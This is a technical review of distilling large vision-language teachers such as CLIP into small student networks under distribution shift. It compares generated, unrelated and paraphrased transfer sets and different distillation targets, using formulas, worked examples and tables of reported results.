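Research on adversarial robustness has meanwhile moved a little closer to DAD's choice of targets. Like DAD, *DARD* (2025) trains the student on the teacher's soft outputs for both the original and the adversarial image. In its tests with a ResNet-18, this worked better than using the outputs for adversarial images alone, which supports DAD's use of both, at least for resistance to attacks.

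*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that some of the most robust teachers produced poor students, and links this to whether images altered to mislead the student also mislead the teacher. The paper's method gives each training image its own weight, and on CIFAR-10 the resulting ResNet-18 was more robust than other distilled students to attacks under distribution shift. DAD avoids this mismatch by altering images to mislead the teacher, but it does not check whether those changes are informative for the student.

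## Do generated or unrelated images make a better transfer set?

DAD's altered photographs are still photographs, so they can't supply other kinds of image that the transfer set lacks. Image generators can make much larger changes, or produce pictures from a text prompt alone. Another option is to distil on real pictures from an unrelated collection. Each approach has worked in some experiments, and in one case the student closed 90% of the gap to a CLIP teacher. But extra pictures don't always help, as Zhou and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion. They help only if the student can learn something from them that it couldn't learn from the old ones, and if the teacher's predictions on them are correct.

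### Editing photographs until the student fails

*Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* presents a method called ConfiG. It edits training images so that the teacher stays confident of the correct class and the student does not. Popp and colleagues, who developed it, start by splitting the student's error under covariate shift, a shift in which the images change but the correct label for any given image does not:

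Δ = Ω + Ψ, where Ω = R_test − R_train and Ψ = R_train − R_distil

R_test is the student's expected loss against the true labels on test images, and R_train is the same loss on images like the training ones. R_distil is the student's average loss against the teacher's soft labels on the transfer set. Suppose R_test is 1.1, R_train is 0.3 and R_distil is 0.2. Then Ω is 0.8 and Ψ is 0.1. A better teacher would reduce Ψ, which depends on how close the teacher's probabilities are to the true ones on ordinary images. ConfiG aims to reduce Ω, which makes up most of the error in this example and comes from the difference between training and test images.

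The main example is a student that learns to classify celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ as male or female. Its transfer set consists of 250 images of young, blond women and 250 images of old men who are not blond. The student can therefore fit every image using hair colour or age alone, much as the two-weight student could rely on x₂. The test set contains all eight combinations of gender, age and hair colour. The teacher is a CLIP ViT-L/14, and the student is a small vision transformer with 5.8 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet.

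After plain distillation, teacher and student disagreed on 2,351 test portraits, and 96% of these belonged to groups missing from the transfer set. The pattern is easier to judge on a second dataset, SpuCo Birds, because its test groups are equal in size. The training images show waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. The two missing combinations make up half of the test images but accounted for 94% of the disagreements. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of what the transfer set lacks, even when nobody knows in advance that hair colour or background is the problem.

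ConfiG uses this sign to generate new images:

1. Distil an auxiliary student on the real images, so that it picks up the misleading features.
2. Take a real image and find inputs from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce it.
3. Choose a different class at random and edit the image towards it through the text prompt, for example from "female face" to "male face".
4. Adjust the diffusion model's inputs by gradient descent to make f_y² + (1 − t_y)² smaller, where f_y and t_y are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the new class.
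5. Distil the final student, replacing each real image with a generated one half of the time.

Suppose the edited portrait shows a man, and the teacher and student give "male" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The quantity in step 4 is then 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. If further changes make the student's probability 0.1 and the teacher's 0.95, the quantity drops to 0.0125. The procedure stops once the quantity is below 0.05, or after ten steps. Lowering the student's probability pushes the picture towards features that mislead the student, such as blond hair on a man. Keeping the teacher's probability high is meant to ensure that the picture still shows a man.

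The table gives average results over six training runs. BAR, the third dataset, has photographs of six sports, and its test photographs come from places that don't appear in training. The share of the gap closed is measured here from a student distilled on real images alone.

| Test | Real images only (%) | With ConfiG (%) | CLIP teacher (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, worst group | 53.4 | 88.2 | 91.9 | 90% |
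| CelebA-HQ, average of the eight groups | 86.9 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 81% |
| SpuCo Birds, worst group | 13.0 | 39.5 | 93.8 | 33% |
| BAR, all images | 37.7 | 58.7 | 95.7 | 36% |

On faces, accuracy for the worst group rose by almost 35 percentage points, while average accuracy over all test portraits rose only from 94.0% to 97.8%. On birds and sports, the student still trailed its teacher by a wide margin.

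The search for disagreement contributed little on faces. When Popp and colleagues stopped after the class edit in step 3, the worst group already reached 87.0%, probably because turning a young blond woman into a man without changing her hair or age produces the kind of portrait that was missing. On BAR, the class edit alone gave 44.1% and the search alone 39.4%, but the two together gave 58.7%. Changing a climber into a diver is a larger edit, and the result may not be informative without guidance.

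ConfiG also compares well with other ways of using a diffusion model. With roughly equal compute, the best of six alternatives reached 75.7% on the worst group of faces. One of them, Diff-Mix, did slightly better than ConfiG on BAR, at 59.3%, though matching ConfiG's compute meant generating 28 times as many images.

A better training recipe reduces ConfiG's gain on BAR from 21 points to 8. The main experiments used only light cropping as ordinary augmentation. With stronger crops, flips and mixup, a student distilled on real images alone reached 61.7%, more than ConfiG achieved with light cropping. Adding ConfiG to the best of the stronger recipes raised accuracy from 61.7% to 69.8%. On the worst group of faces, however, no recipe without generated images did better than 74.4%, so cropping and blending can't replace the missing portraits.

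Popp and colleagues also show theoretically that generated images can shrink Ω, but their argument holds the student fixed. Suppose this student's loss is 0.2 on real training images, 3 on generated ones and 2 on test images. An equal mixture of real and generated images raises the training loss to 1.6, which shrinks the gap between training and test loss from 1.8 to 0.4. The test loss is still 2. The training loss is now a better guide to how the student will do under shift, but the argument doesn't show that training on the mixture lowers the test loss. The table above gives the empirical evidence on whether it does.

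These experiments mostly test new combinations of familiar features, such as blond hair on a man, and provide little evidence about new styles such as sketches. The test closest to ImageNet used 100 of its classes, with 100 training images each, chosen because they strongly showed a misleading feature. ConfiG raised a small student's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.0%, but in a single run and with a teacher other than CLIP. Some of the student's gain may also come from Stable Diffusion, which must have learned what a blond man looks like in order to generate one.

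### Distilling CLIP without real images

A class name may be enough to generate a transfer set, without the real photographs that ConfiG starts from. In *Distilling Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) distilled CLIP into a ResNet-18 using only generated pictures. Their generator was a VQGAN, the image-rebuilding network from DAD, which decodes a code into a picture. They kept CLIP and the VQGAN fixed and changed the code by gradient descent to bring CLIP's vector for the picture closer to its vector for a prompt such as "A dog". They made 3,000 pictures per class this way, then trained the student to reproduce CLIP's distances between each picture and all the class names.

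The student never trains on real images, though CLIP and the VQGAN had both learned from them. Images generated from the same short prompt tend to look almost identical, so Xuan and colleagues tried three ways of varying the prompt to make the images more diverse.

Mix-Prompt adds a style from a list of 86 words and phrases collected from the internet. It then blends the text vectors of two such prompts for the same class, so the result can lie between two named styles. Random-Prompt replaces the style word with an invented one. CLIP represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, and the invented word gets

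v = μ + 10 · ε · σ

for each number in the list, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary and ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The factor of 10 takes the invented words well outside the usual range. Reducing it to 1 lowered the student's accuracy on sketches from 38.2% to 27.5%.

Contrastive-Prompt starts from such an invented word and improves it by gradient descent. The loss pushes the prompt's text vector away from those of earlier prompts, which are stored in a memory bank. It also keeps the vector close to that of a copy of the prompt in which some letters of "in the style of" are shuffled. The class name never changes.

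Contrastive-Prompt gave the best average on every dataset. The table compares it with the plain prompt for a ResNet-18 student. VLCS and ImageCLEF-DA combine photographs from several collections, and VisDA has synthetic and real images of 12 classes.

| Test set | Plain prompt (%) | Contrastive-Prompt (%) | CLIP ViT-B/32 teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 52.8 | 76.6 | 94.2 |
| VLCS | 57.9 | 74.3 | 75.3 |
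| ImageCLEF-DA | 73.1 | 80.4 | 90.1 |
| VisDA, synthetic images | 70.0 | 70.1 | 85.7 |
| VisDA, real images | 65.6 | 70.5 | 82.1 |

The near-match with CLIP on VLCS is less impressive because CLIP does poorly on LabelMe, one of the four collections, scoring 56.4% to the student's 61.7%. On PACS, a more informative test, the student reached 93.4% on photographs, 6 points behind CLIP. The gap was largest on sketches, which differ most from photographs. Varied prompts raised the student's accuracy there from 25.3% with the plain prompt to 52.8%, but CLIP scored 84.1%.

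In the *ShiftKD* experiments, a ResNet-18 distilled on real PACS images in other styles scored 81.1%, less than 5 points above Xuan and colleagues' student, which was trained on no real PACS images. The comparison is rough because the *ShiftKD* student had a much weaker teacher but benefited from ImageNet pretraining. Still, it suggests that class names can replace a good deal of collected data when the teacher is strong.

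A few styles provide most of the benefit of stylistic variety. With Mix-Prompt, ten randomly chosen styles raised the average on PACS from 52.8% to 71.2%, and using all 86 added only another 1.5 points. The list may have included words such as "sketch" or "cartoon", in which case the generated images would have shared styles with the test images. Random-Prompt can't have had this advantage, and it was 12 points worse than Mix-Prompt on sketches, though only 1 point worse on cartoons. If the styles a student will be used on are known in advance, naming them in the prompts will probably help.

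Contrastive-Prompt's pictures were more varied, but they did not adapt the student to VisDA's synthetic images. Recognition of people improved by nearly 14 points, but skateboards and trains became harder to recognise, so the average barely changed.

### Unrelated photographs and abstract patterns

Transfer images, whether generated or real, don't necessarily have to show the teacher's classes. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) trained ResNet-50 teachers on six datasets and distilled them with a wide range of substitute datasets of at most 50,000 images each. Some substitutes were abstract patterns from OpenGL shaders, which are short programs that compute the colour of every pixel. Others were random coloured shapes or plain noise. The table shows, for three of the teachers, how well a ResNet-18 student classified the teacher's usual test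 images.

| Transfer set | CIFAR-10 teacher (%) | Tiny ImageNet teacher (%) | Pets teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own training images | 96.0 | 67.1 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 94.7 | 59.4 | 85.0 |
| Shader patterns | 94.0 | 56.9 | 72.6 |
| Food photographs | 93.2 | 40.1 | 60.9 |
| Random coloured shapes | 92.1 | 28.0 | 42.2 |
| Noise | 69.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Aircraft photographs | 11.4 | 11.3 | 6.5 |

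A student can learn to recognise CIFAR-10's cats and lorries from abstract patterns, which work better than photographs of food. On harder tasks, with 200 classes or closely related pet breeds, the substitutes fell further behind the teacher's own training images. Those images were usually best, but a larger set from another source can make up for the difference. The Pets teacher had only about 3,600 training images, and when Frank and Davis instead used 50,000 ImageNet photographs of the same breeds, the student improved from 86.8% to 90.7%.

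Good transfer sets tended to make the teacher predict every class about equally often. Frank and Davis measured this as the entropy of the teacher's predicted classes divided by the entropy of a uniform distribution over the classes. The score is 1 if the teacher predicts all classes equally often and 0 if it puts every image in the same class. A teacher that split its predictions evenly between two of ten classes would score ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.30. For the CIFAR-10 teacher, the shader patterns scored 0.94 and the aircraft photographs 0.12. CIFAR-10 has an aeroplane class, so the teacher presumably put nearly all the aircraft there, and the student learned almost nothing about the other nine classes.

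A transfer set needs variety among the images assigned to each class as well as balance across classes. Without augmentation or mixup, students distilled on shader patterns reached 31.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.0% when both were strong. Students distilled on real CIFAR-10 images depended on augmentation much less, reaching 87.3% and 95.7% under the same two conditions. Extreme augmentation lowered the result for real images to 94.0%, about the same as for the patterns. Augmentation that strong may have distorted the photographs so much that they were no closer to ordinary ones than the patterns were.

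Images near the boundary between two classes also helped. Frank and Davis altered the aircraft photographs to cross the CIFAR-10 teacher's boundaries, making pairs that fell just on either side and other images deeper inside each class. This raised the student's accuracy from 11.4% to 88.1%. The teacher's soft labels mattered more for unrelated images. Replacing soft labels with hard ones lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with shader patterns but made almost no difference with real CIFAR-10 images.

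These findings concern ordinary accuracy and do not show whether a student keeps a teacher's robustness. None of the teachers was CLIP, and the test images came from the same source as the teacher's training images. The photographs in the test were therefore a shift only for the student, which had trained on patterns. The experiment did not test the student on images that were new to both models, such as sketches.

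The balance measure would also miss the main problem with distilling CLIP on ImageNet. ImageNet contains similar numbers of photographs in each class, and CLIP classifies most of them correctly, so the dataset should score close to 1, and would do so even if it included no drawings. Detecting the problem would require measuring variety in style as well as in class.

More powerful teachers were harder to distil with substitute images. When Frank and Davis used a small vision transformer as the Pets teacher, the student trained on shader patterns reached only 26.0% accuracy, although the teacher was slightly better than the ResNet-50. Training three times as long raised the student's accuracy by more than 7 points. CLIP is larger and was trained on far more varied images, so abstract patterns are unlikely to distil it efficiently.

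### The same idea with text

Language models allow a more direct test of the quality of generated inputs, because a paraphrase can change an example's wording without changing its answer. Kannangara and Dutta (2026) report in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* that the gap between teacher and student is substantially larger on shifted text than on ordinary text. To reduce this gap, they distil on paraphrases and give more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer is stable.

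They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write up to five variants of each training example. In natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a variant might express the second sentence in words that hardly overlap with the first. This stops the student from treating shared words as proof that one follows from the other. The average disagreement between the teacher's answers to all pairs of variants is D, and the example's weight is

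w = exp(−D / τ)

before rescaling, so that the weights average one in each training batch. Suppose the teacher gives the same answer to two variants and a completely different one to a third, with disagreement measured from 0 to 1. The three pairs have disagreements of 0, 1 and 1, so D is 0.67. With τ = 1, the usual setting, the weight is 0.51, compared with 1 for an example on which all three answers match. The weight applies only to the soft-label term, so on unstable examples the student relies more on the true label.

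The method beat standard distillation by an average of 4.34 points on inference and 14.94 on question answering, across two model families and two shifted test sets for each task. Kannangara and Dutta also distilled students on the same paraphrases with equal weights, so the effect of the paraphrases can be separated from that of the weighting.

| Average gain under shift over standard distillation (points) | Paraphrases, equal weights | Paraphrases, weighted by stability |
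|---|---|---|
| Inference, DeBERTa-v3 student | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Inference, Qwen2.5 student | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Question answering, DeBERTa-v3 student | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Question answering, Qwen2.5 student | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Inference, both | 2.60 | 4.34 |
| Question answering, both | 14.48 | 14.94 |

The paraphrases produced 97% of the gain on question answering and 60% of the gain on inference. Weighting mattered mainly for the Qwen2.5 student on inference, where the paraphrases alone had no effect on average. Its effect was modest elsewhere, partly because most examples had similar weights. On inference data, the weights averaged 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

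Some of the benefit credited to paraphrases could come from longer training, as Ponnock's results with images suggest. Students trained with and without paraphrases had the same number of epochs, but the paraphrases made each epoch about five times as long. A fair control would give the standard students as many training steps as the students trained with paraphrases.

Ordinary question answering became much worse. On SQuAD-v2, the source of the training questions, the DeBERTa-v3 student fell from 70.6 to 51.4 on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answers, and the Qwen2.5 student fell from 75.5 to 48.8. The drops were almost the same with equal weights, so the paraphrases must be responsible. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original distribution. Alternatively, the students may have become too willing to answer, which would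 lower their scores because SQuAD-v2 deliberately includes unanswerable questions. If the shifted tests contain fewer of these, part of the 14.94 points would reflect this willingness to answer rather than better reading.

### When generated inputs mislead the student

A generator can change what the label describes. ActGen, which Popp and colleagues compared with ConfiG, looks for images that the student finds difficult. Without a teacher to check the class, it may turn a man into a woman when it was only supposed to change his hair. Xuan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why pushing apart only the prompts for the same class worked less well than pushing all prompts apart. The invented styles may have drifted towards other classes, so that a picture of one category took on features of another.

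As with DAD's altered photographs, the teacher's soft labels limit the harm. If a generator turns a man into a woman and CLIP labels the image as a woman, the image doesn't add the missing kind of man, but its label is still correct.

Generated images can also match the teacher's training data too closely. For a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, Xuan and colleagues added a common penalty that keeps the statistics of the teacher's internal features on generated images close to those on its training data. The penalty made the images more typical of CLIP's training data, but less varied and less like the test images. CLIP was trained on web images, many of which contain text, and stray letters began to appear in the generated images. Average accuracy on PACS fell from 68.8% to 62.2%.

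The teacher's own errors are the hardest to notice. CLIP classified SpuCo Birds poorly when Popp and colleagues used "waterbird" and "landbird" as class names, because those names refer to the misleading background. They avoided this by using CLIP to classify the birds by species, then grouping the species into the two classes. If they had kept the original names, CLIP could have taught the student the same mistake on the generated images too.

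A weaker teacher also limits how much the new images can help. With a smaller CLIP model trained on 15 million images as the teacher, ConfiG still raised the student's average over the eight groups of faces from 83.4% to 90.2%, but the stronger CLIP's student reached 95.7%. The weaker teacher scored 92.2%, so even a student that copied it perfectly would have fallen short of 95.7%.

Neither confidence nor stability guarantees that the teacher is right. ConfiG searches for images the teacher is confident about, which may include some that the teacher gets wrong. Kannangara and Dutta's weights have the same weakness, because a teacher that gives the same wrong answer to all six versions of a question gets full weight. Their theoretical guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the effects of misleading features on the teacher's answers average out to zero. When one model both guides the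 generator and labels the results, the same error can affect both steps and go unnoticed, so it would be sensible to have people or an unrelated model check a sample of the images.

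## Should the student copy class probabilities, image features or the link to text?

Most of the students described so far copied CLIP's class probabilities. A student can also learn to reproduce the image vectors that CLIP uses to calculate those probabilities, or to place its own vectors correctly among CLIP's text vectors.

Whether copying the link to text helps depends partly on what "out-of-distribution" means. It usually means unfamiliar images of familiar classes, but some researchers also use the term for classes that never occurred in the transfer set. For example, a student might learn from 51 kinds of flower and then have to tell 51 others apart. An ordinary classifier can't attempt this because it has no outputs for the new classes. CLIP's text encoder turns any class name into a vector, so a student whose image vectors fit CLIP's text vectors can attempt it.

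### Classes the student has never seen

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) studied this harder case in *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability*. They distilled CLIP ViT-L/14 into a ResNet-18 on six datasets of birds, cars, flowers, food, scenes and general objects. In most of them, they held out about half the classes from training. The student started from random weights, so it could not have seen the held-out classes in earlier training. It replaced only CLIP's image encoder and still used CLIP's text encoder.

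Let s(x) be the student's vector for image x, v(x) CLIP's image vector and t_y CLIP's text vector for class y, all scaled to length one. The simplest loss uses only the labels and the text vectors:

L_label = −log [ exp(s(x)·t_y / τ) / Σ_k exp(s(x)·t_k / τ) ]

It pulls the student's vector towards the text vector of the correct class and away from those of the other training classes. Here τ is a temperature. To copy CLIP's image vectors as well, one can add the squared error

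L_sq = ‖s(x) − v(x)‖²

or a contrastive loss

L_con = −log [ exp(−‖s(x) − v(x)‖² / τ) / Σ_x′ exp(−‖s(x) − v(x′)‖² / τ) ]

where x′ runs over x and the images being compared with it. The contrastive loss is small when the student's vector is much closer to CLIP's vector for the same image than to CLIP's vectors for other images.

A vision-language loss copies the link to text:

L_VL = KL(P_CLIP ‖ P_student) if CLIP classifies x correctly, and 0 otherwise

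The probabilities P come from the similarities between an image's vector and the 256 class descriptions most similar to the image according to CLIP. Only one of the six datasets has more than 256 training classes. On the other five, P covers every class, so L_VL is the KL term of plain distillation, computed only on the images that CLIP classifies correctly.

The table gives average accuracy over the six datasets. The last column shows accuracy after the student trained further on five labelled images of each new class. For the two combinations with the vision-language loss, Li and colleagues report the better of the results with and without squared error.

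| Losses | Seen classes (%) | Unseen classes (%) | Unseen classes after five examples each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 65.4 | 12.8 | 30.3 |
| Squared error | 33.2 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Label, squared error | 67.4 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| Contrastive | 48.6 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
| Label, contrastive | 67.3 | 19.8 | 38.7 |
| Label, contrastive, vision-language | 68.7 | 21.7 | 40.5 |
| Contrastive, vision-language | 56.6 | 22.4 | 32.5 |
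| CLIP teacher | 76.4 | 79.1 | – |

The best combination raised accuracy on unseen classes from 12.8% to 22.4%, closing about 14% of the gap to CLIP. The comparison is a little unfair to the student, because CLIP's training data contained many concepts similar to these classes. Most of the improvement came from the contrastive loss. However, Li and colleagues did not report results for the label and vision-language losses without the contrastive loss, so we can't tell how much class probabilities alone would have improved the student.

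Dropping the label loss slightly improved accuracy on unseen classes but lowered it by 12 points on seen ones. The label loss trains the student to rely on whatever separates the training classes, which may not separate new ones.

### Why a smaller feature error did not help

On the food dataset, the student that copied CLIP's image vectors more accurately generalised less well. The student trained on squared error alone had an average squared error of 0.24, equivalent to an angle of 28 degrees between its vectors and CLIP's, and classified 17.0% of the unseen foods correctly. The student trained with the label and contrastive losses had a squared error of 1.29 and an angle of 69 degrees, but classified 30.5% correctly.

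A student with a smaller feature error can still classify worse, because classification depends on which vector is nearest, not on how near it is. Suppose CLIP's vectors for a cheesecake and a pizza are 20 degrees apart. One student places the cheesecake 15 degrees from CLIP's cheesecake vector, in the direction of the pizza. Its squared error is 0.07, but its vector is now only 5 degrees from the pizza. Another student misses by 40 degrees in the opposite direction. Its squared error is 0.47, but its vector is still closer to the cheesecake than to the pizza.

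The contrastive loss does not change when an error adds the same amount to the squared distance from each of CLIP's image vectors, because the extra factor cancels in the fraction. The squared error penalises such errors even though they need not change any prediction, and it gives no special weight to the small differences that separate one image from another.

Li and colleagues checked this on the flowers by counting how often the student's vector for an image was closer to CLIP's vector for that image than to CLIP's vector for any other image. This was true for 3% of the training images with the label loss and squared error, and for 30.5% when the contrastive loss was added. For images of unseen flowers, the figure rose only from 0.4% to 2.2%. The student learned much of how CLIP arranges the training images, but this carried over poorly to new classes.

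The student's size doesn't explain the inaccurate copies. A ResNet-50 trained to copy CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder had the same squared error on food as the ResNet-18 trained to copy the much larger transformer. Stanton and colleagues also found that students often fail to match even teachers of their own architecture.

### What better class descriptions add

More detailed class descriptions can also improve the text vectors. The experiments above used only "A photo of a" followed by the class name. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a sentence about the appearance and shape of each class, so the entry for a lotus might mention large, round leaves and pink petals. A student not trained on images of lotuses may still have learned these features from other flowers. With these descriptions, average accuracy on unseen classes rose from 21.7% to 23.6%.

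Captions generated for each training image helped much less, raising accuracy only to 21.9%, or to 24.1% when combined with the class descriptions. A caption such as "a white car is parked in a field" does little to identify the car's model. Li and colleagues also tried learning the opening words of the prompt during training instead of writing them by hand. Without the richer descriptions, this reduced accuracy on unseen classes to 17.2%, probably because the learned words fit the training classes too closely.

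The student used the new descriptions both in training and at test time, so some of the 1.9-point gain may come from comparing test images with better text vectors rather than from a better student. Asking ChatGPT for more detailed descriptions raised accuracy slightly on general objects but lowered it by a point on cars, perhaps because some of the details were not visible in the images.

In a robotics test, the student had to decide which named household objects a robot could grasp from a pile, including objects that had not appeared in training. The descriptions raised its accuracy on these new objects from 76.3% to 83.0% but made it less useful, because the F1 score for objects actually in the pile fell from 23.7% to 11.7%. The student ignored unfamiliar objects more often, which is correct when they are absent. A few examples of the new objects fixed much of this problem.

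### Familiar classes in unfamiliar styles

Two other methods use CLIP's text vectors for the more common problem of recognising known classes in new kinds of image. Both follow the domain generalisation protocol, in which a student trains on all but one of a dataset's styles or sources and is tested on the one left out. The main benchmarks are PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. The students start from ImageNet-trained weights.

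In *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed RISE, which adds text guidance to plain distillation. They argue that a picture of a dog shows its colour, pose and background, while the phrase "a photo of a dog" conveys little besides the dog. A student that moves its image vectors towards the phrase's vector should therefore learn to ignore style.

Since the word "photo" still implies a style, RISE averages the text vectors from 80 templates published with CLIP, including "a tattoo of the {}". Call the average for class y ē_y. For each training style d, RISE also computes an anchor e_{d,y} from a phrase such as "a cartoon of a dog". The student's loss then has four parts:

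- the cross-entropy with the label
- the KL divergence from CLIP's class probabilities
- an absolute term, which rewards a high cosine similarity between s(x) and ē_y
- a relative term, Σ_d [cos(s(x), e_{d,y}) − cos(ē_y, e_{d,y})]²

The relative term helps fix the position of the student's image vectors. If the average dog vector has a similarity of 0.9 to "a cartoon of a dog" and 0.95 to "a photo of a dog", the student's vector for any picture of a dog should have the same two similarities.

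Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification*, dropped the class probabilities altogether. Their method, VL2V-ADiP, trains the student to match two vectors at once:

L = −½ [ cos(s(x), t_y) + cos(s(x), v(x)) ]

The text vector t_y describes the class in a way that hardly depends on style, and CLIP's image vector v(x) represents the particular picture. Training has two stages. The first freezes the ImageNet-trained network and fits only a linear layer that converts its features into CLIP's vector space. The second freezes that layer and trains the network. At test time, the student picks the class whose text vector is nearest. Training the linear layer and the network together instead lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 79.5% to 73.2%. Addepalli and colleagues think the two stages preserve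 more of what the network learned from ImageNet.

The table compares the methods under distribution shift, all with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the teacher. Huang and colleagues used the four benchmarks named above. Addepalli and colleagues added DomainNet and averaged each student's weights over part of its training.

| Experiment | Labels only (%) | Plain distillation (%) | RISE (%) | VL2V-ADiP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
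| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.6 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 73.8 | – |
| Addepalli and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Addepalli and colleagues, ViT-S/16 | 68.9 | 69.1 | – | 71.7 |
| Addepalli and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 66.9 | 66.8 | – | 68.3 |

RISE gained most of its advantage from plain distillation, which provided 3.0 of the 4.3 points for the ResNet-50. Text guidance provided the other 1.3. VL2V-ADiP improved on plain distillation by more than RISE did, especially for the ViT-B/16. That student was about 89% accurate on ordinary images whether it was trained with labels, plain distillation or VL2V-ADiP, so VL2V-ADiP's 3.5-point advantage over labels can't come from making the student a better classifier in general. The advantage also seems too large to be chance, since average accuracy varied by less than a point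 between random seeds.

Plain distillation added about three points in Huang and colleagues' experiments but didn't help in Addepalli and colleagues'. The reason may be how Addepalli and colleagues turned CLIP's similarities into probabilities. The published CLIP models multiply the similarities by about 100 before the softmax. In Addepalli and colleagues' formula, the lowest temperature they tried, 0.1, multiplies them by only 10. If a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to the correct class and 0.2 to each of OfficeHome's 64 others, a factor of 100 gives the correct class a probability of 99.7%. With a factor of 10, the probability is only 4%, so the soft labels contain very little information. If their code follows the formula, the advantage of VL2V-ADiP over plain distillation is probably smaller than their results suggest.

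Comparing results across the two papers supports the same conclusion. On the four shared benchmarks, VL2V-ADiP brought a ResNet-50 to an average of 73.5%, slightly below the 73.8% that Huang and colleagues reported for RISE. Their recipes differ in several ways, and RISE benefited from a teacher fine-tuned for Terra Incognita, on which zero-shot CLIP does badly. But the papers' versions of plain distillation differ enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

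### Is it the text that helps?

CLIP's text vectors vary less with style than its image vectors. Addepalli and colleagues used CLIP to classify PACS images by their similarity to each class's text vector, and accuracy was 96.1%. Accuracy was 79.0% when they instead used similarity to the average of CLIP's image vectors for each class in the training styles.

Text vectors alone don't appear to be enough to teach a student robustness. When Addepalli and colleagues removed the image vectors from their loss, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 79.5% to 75.2%, slightly below the 76.0% of a student trained only on labels. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that training a new image encoder against CLIP's text encoder produced no effective robustness. The text vector for "dog" is the same for every picture of a dog, so on its own it gives the student little more information than a label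 does.

Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On PACS, adding the absolute term to plain distillation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 88.4% to 89.0% when the target was a text vector, but didn't raise it when the target was an image vector. However, their student already learned about individual images from CLIP's class probabilities, whereas VL2V-ADiP's student learns about them only from the image vector. Together, the results suggest that a student needs CLIP's response to each image in some form, and that text vectors are a useful addition.

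The gain from the absolute term depends on the wording of the prompts. When Huang and colleagues used only "a photo of a {class}" instead of the 80 templates, the term brought the student to 88.5%, barely above plain distillation. The 80 templates include sketches and cartoons, two of the four styles in PACS, so RISE's prompts can include the style that the benchmark holds out for testing. A gain of half a point could also be chance, since Addepalli and colleagues' results on PACS varied by about that much between seeds.

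CLIP probably saw all of these styles, including sketches, in its web training data. A student distilled from CLIP on photographs, paintings and cartoons therefore probably gets indirect help with sketches. This is fine for someone who wants a small model that recognises sketches. But the benchmark no longer tests whether a method can handle a style absent from training, so comparing distilled students with students trained without CLIP is unfair.

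### Copying CLIP's vectors on web images

The transfer sets so far were small or narrow. *CLIP-KD* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2023) compared distillation targets on about 15 million image-text pairs from two web collections, CC3M and CC12M. Each student was a small CLIP model with its own text encoder. Its ViT-T/16 image encoder had 5.6 million parameters, compared with 86.2 million in the teacher's ViT-B/16. The teacher had trained on the same pairs. Each student trained with the ordinary CLIP loss plus one or more distillation terms.

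Feature distillation adds the squared error between the student's and teacher's vectors, for images and for captions. Relational distillation copies how similar each image is to all the captions in the batch. If v_k is the vector of image k and c_j that of caption j, the similarities become probabilities

p_k[j] = exp(v_k·c_j / τ) / Σ_b exp(v_k·c_b / τ)

and the loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's versions, calculated from images to captions and from captions to images. Interactive contrastive learning trains the student's image vector to pick out the teacher's vector for the right caption, and does the same for the student's captions and the teacher's images. Gradient distillation matches the derivatives of the CLIP loss with respect to each vector.

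| Added term | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| Gradients | 31.5 | 37.9 | 19.1 |
| Relations | 31.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Interactive contrast | 33.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |
| Features | 34.2 | 42.7 | 21.4 |
| Features, contrast and relations | 34.9 | 43.5 | 21.9 |
| Teacher | 37.0 | 48.4 | 26.0 |

Copying features worked best and closed 55% of the gap to the teacher on ImageNet-R, while copying gradients closed 17%. Most of the improvement on ImageNet-R comes from the student getting better at classification generally. Across the eight undistilled CLIP models that Yang and colleagues trained on these pairs, each extra point on ImageNet goes with about 1.6 points on ImageNet-R. At that rate, the 3.6-point ImageNet gain from feature distillation would account for 5.8 of the 7.0 points gained on ImageNet-R.

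Yang and colleagues also found that students did better the more closely their vectors resembled the teacher's, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. The difference in transfer sets is the most likely explanation. With 15 million varied pairs, a student that reproduces the teacher's vectors during training will also reproduce them on most test images. Li and colleagues' student learned from as few as 2,874 images and was tested on classes absent from those images. Yang and colleagues' students also always trained with the CLIP loss, which teaches them to tell images apart. A student that copies vectors by squared error alone lacks this help. Neither group tested these explanations directly.

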